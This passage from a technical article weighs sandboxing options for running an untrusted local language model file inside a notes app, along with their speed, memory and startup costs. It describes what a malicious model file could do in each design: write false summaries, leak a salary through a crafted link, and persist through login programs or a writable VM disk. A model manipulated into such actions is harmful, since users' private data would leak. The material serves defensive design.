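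| Separate process, same account | The same files, and sometimes other programs' memory | The same files | The same | Nothing for the user's files |
| Restricted process without a GPU | The model and the job note | Its own memory and the summary | The malicious model file | A flaw in the broker or the operating system's kernel |
| Virtual machine | Everything inside the virtual machine | Everything inside the virtual machine | The model file and any changes to the virtual disk | A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device |

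Loading the model in a separate process under the same user account hardly slows an attacker. It mainly protects the user from losing unsaved notes when a model crashes.

In the restricted process, the attacker gets the job note but can't open the other notes or contact a server. They can still write a false summary. They could also put the salary from the note into a web link, and if the user clicked it, the browser would send the salary to the attacker. Restarting the process doesn't help if the user keeps loading the same model file, but deleting the file removes the attacker. In the first two designs, a program the attacker added to the login list would remain after the file was deleted.

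A virtual machine gives better protection against kernel flaws, but with typical settings it can protect the job note less well than the restricted process. Most virtual machines have a network connection, so the attacker can send the note out. They also have a writable disk, where the attacker can leave a program that reads every later note, even after the user deletes the model. The developer should disconnect the network and restore a clean disk after each session, and can also run the restricted process inside the virtual machine so that the attacker needs at least two flaws to get out.

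Giving the restricted process a GPU would add the graphics driver to the last column.

### Message traffic

Separating the model from the rest of the application adds messages, but very little data. At 20 tokens per second, a model process that sends each token as a 4-byte number sends

20 × 4 = 80 bytes per second.

The minimal protocol's 12-byte header raises the traffic to 320 bytes per second. If the application chooses the next token itself and needs scores for all 128,000 possible tokens, the traffic rises to 20 × 512,000 bytes, or about 10 MB per second. In the same second, the processor reads all 3.5 GB of weights 20 times, for a total of 70 GB, which is almost 7,000 times as much data as the full scores. Waking the receiving process for each message also takes time, but usually only microseconds, and the tokens are 50 milliseconds apart.

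Dividing a program in the wrong place can create too much traffic between processes. Ahad and colleagues studied a program that grades exams and calls 86 library functions. Giving each function its own process meant moving 355 MB between processes to grade one 1.7 MB image. They also tried thousands of random ways to group the functions. Going from four groups to five increased the average overhead by a factor of 1.4, because two functions that shared a lot of data in a busy loop often ended up in different processes. In a language model, the busy loop is the pass through the layers for each token. The whole loop should stay in one process, which the minimal protocol allows because it sends only text in and tokens out.

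### Start-up time

Starting a process and restricting it usually takes a fraction of a second. Reading 3.5 GB from disk at 2 GB per second takes another 1.75 seconds, but an application without isolation has to read the same data. Isolation adds a noticeable delay only when the broker starts new processes more often than it otherwise would.

*Reuse or Reload*, a test by Union.ai, which sells software for managing such jobs, shows how long this delay can get. The test ran 500 questions through a model with seven billion weights, in ten batches on one data-centre GPU. The job took 404 seconds when the batches reused a container and 1,665 seconds when each batch started a new one. In the slower run, the GPU was computing only 16% of the time.

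If each batch started one container, every extra start added more than two minutes. A laptop user would probably see a much shorter delay. The test used vLLM, a server engine, and ran the two versions on different management systems, so the fresh containers may not explain the whole difference. Union.ai also has a commercial interest in the result because its product reuses containers. Still, the test is a good reason not to start a new process for every question.

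### Memory

The memory cost depends mainly on whether the processes can share the weights. Suppose four clients use the same 3.5 GB model on the processor, and each has a conversation of 4,000 tokens. The engine keeps a key-value cache for each conversation. For a model built like Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers each for the key and the value in every layer, one token at two bytes per number needs

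2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes.

A conversation of 4,000 tokens therefore takes about 2.1 GB, and four take 8.4 GB. Many newer models need less.

| Arrangement | Weights | Four conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process for all clients | 3.5 GB | 8.4 GB | 11.9 GB |
| Four processes that map the same file | 3.5 GB | 8.4 GB | 11.9 GB |
| Four processes with their own copies | 14 GB | 8.4 GB | 22.4 GB |

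Conversations take up the same amount of memory in every arrangement, so separate processes need almost no extra as long as they share the weights. Some engines rearrange the weights to suit the processor while loading them, and each process then gets its own copy. The developer should therefore measure how much memory a second process adds before promising each client its own. Each virtual machine normally needs its own copy of the weights too.

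Containers add little memory by comparison. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 MB for an idle container and 200 MB at peak. Those containers held an agent's tools, not a model, and the figures include the programs running inside them, so the container itself probably uses less. gVisor's *Performance Guide* describes its own memory use as small and mostly fixed for each sandbox.

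### Inference speed

Most kinds of isolation slow a program down by a few percent at most, according to the available measurements.

| Kind of isolation | What the researchers or developers tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five processes with system call filters (FreePart) | 23 image and machine-learning programs | 3.68% on average |
| gVisor | A calculation of prime numbers | None for calculation |
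| Virtual machine | Llama 2 on a server processor | 1.82% to 5.38% |
| GPU calls redirected through shared memory | A language-model server | Less than 0.5% |

FreePart normally passes only a short reference to the data through the main program, and the process that needs the data copies it directly from the process that holds it. About 95% of the copies in the tests worked this way. Without this optimization, FreePart's overhead would have been 9.7%. A broker saves time for the same reason when it passes the model process a file descriptor instead of gigabytes of weights.

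The gVisor test covered only arithmetic. Loading a model under gVisor could be slower, because opening and mapping files requires system calls. Containers that share the computer's kernel should slow inference even less than gVisor, since they add no second kernel.

The virtual-machine figures come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), which compared Llama 2 on a physical server with the same model in an ordinary virtual machine. With the largest slowdown in the reported range, a model that normally produces 20 tokens per second would produce about 19. The tests used Intel's inference library on a 32-core server processor, so llama.cpp on a laptop could give a different result.

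Chrapek and colleagues mainly studied Intel's TDX, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the computer's owner. TDX raised the overhead to between 5.51% and 10.68%. Someone running a stranger's model at home needs to protect the computer from the virtual machine instead, so they have little reason to accept the overhead of encryption.

The last row comes from *Here is a GIFT* (2026), which describes a system for keeping users' data apart on a shared server. The complete system reduced throughput by up to 2.3% with one serving program and 4.1% with another. This is encouraging for designs that send GPU commands through a separate process. But GIFT tracks where data goes and doesn't check for commands that could exploit the driver, so a process that checked every command might reduce throughput more.

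None of these tests measured llama.cpp in a process restricted by Landlock and seccomp. The slowdown should be very small, because both controls act only when a program makes a system call, and llama.cpp makes few system calls between tokens when it runs a model on the processor.

Giving up the GPU slows inference far more than any of these measures. In the earlier example, a laptop processor produced at most 20 tokens per second and a graphics card could reach 100, so a 100-token summary would take five seconds instead of one. The slowest virtual machine in Chrapek and colleagues' tests would add about a quarter of a second to the five. This delay is acceptable for an application that writes short summaries, but probably not for a coding agent that produces thousands of tokens for each task. The agent's developer will have to choose between exposing the graphics driver and building a separate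 GPU process.

### Development work

The developer also has to build and maintain the separation. OpenSSH's developers added about 3,000 lines of code for theirs. The FreePart prototype has 3,829 lines, and each program also needs an hour of automatic analysis. A desktop application needs different sandboxes for Linux, Windows and macOS, and each one can break when an engine or graphics driver starts using a new system call. Chrome's developers had to loosen their sandbox for a library that tried to count processor cores. A small team may find it easier to support one engine on the CPU first, with an automatic test that loads a model and then tries to open a note and a network connection.
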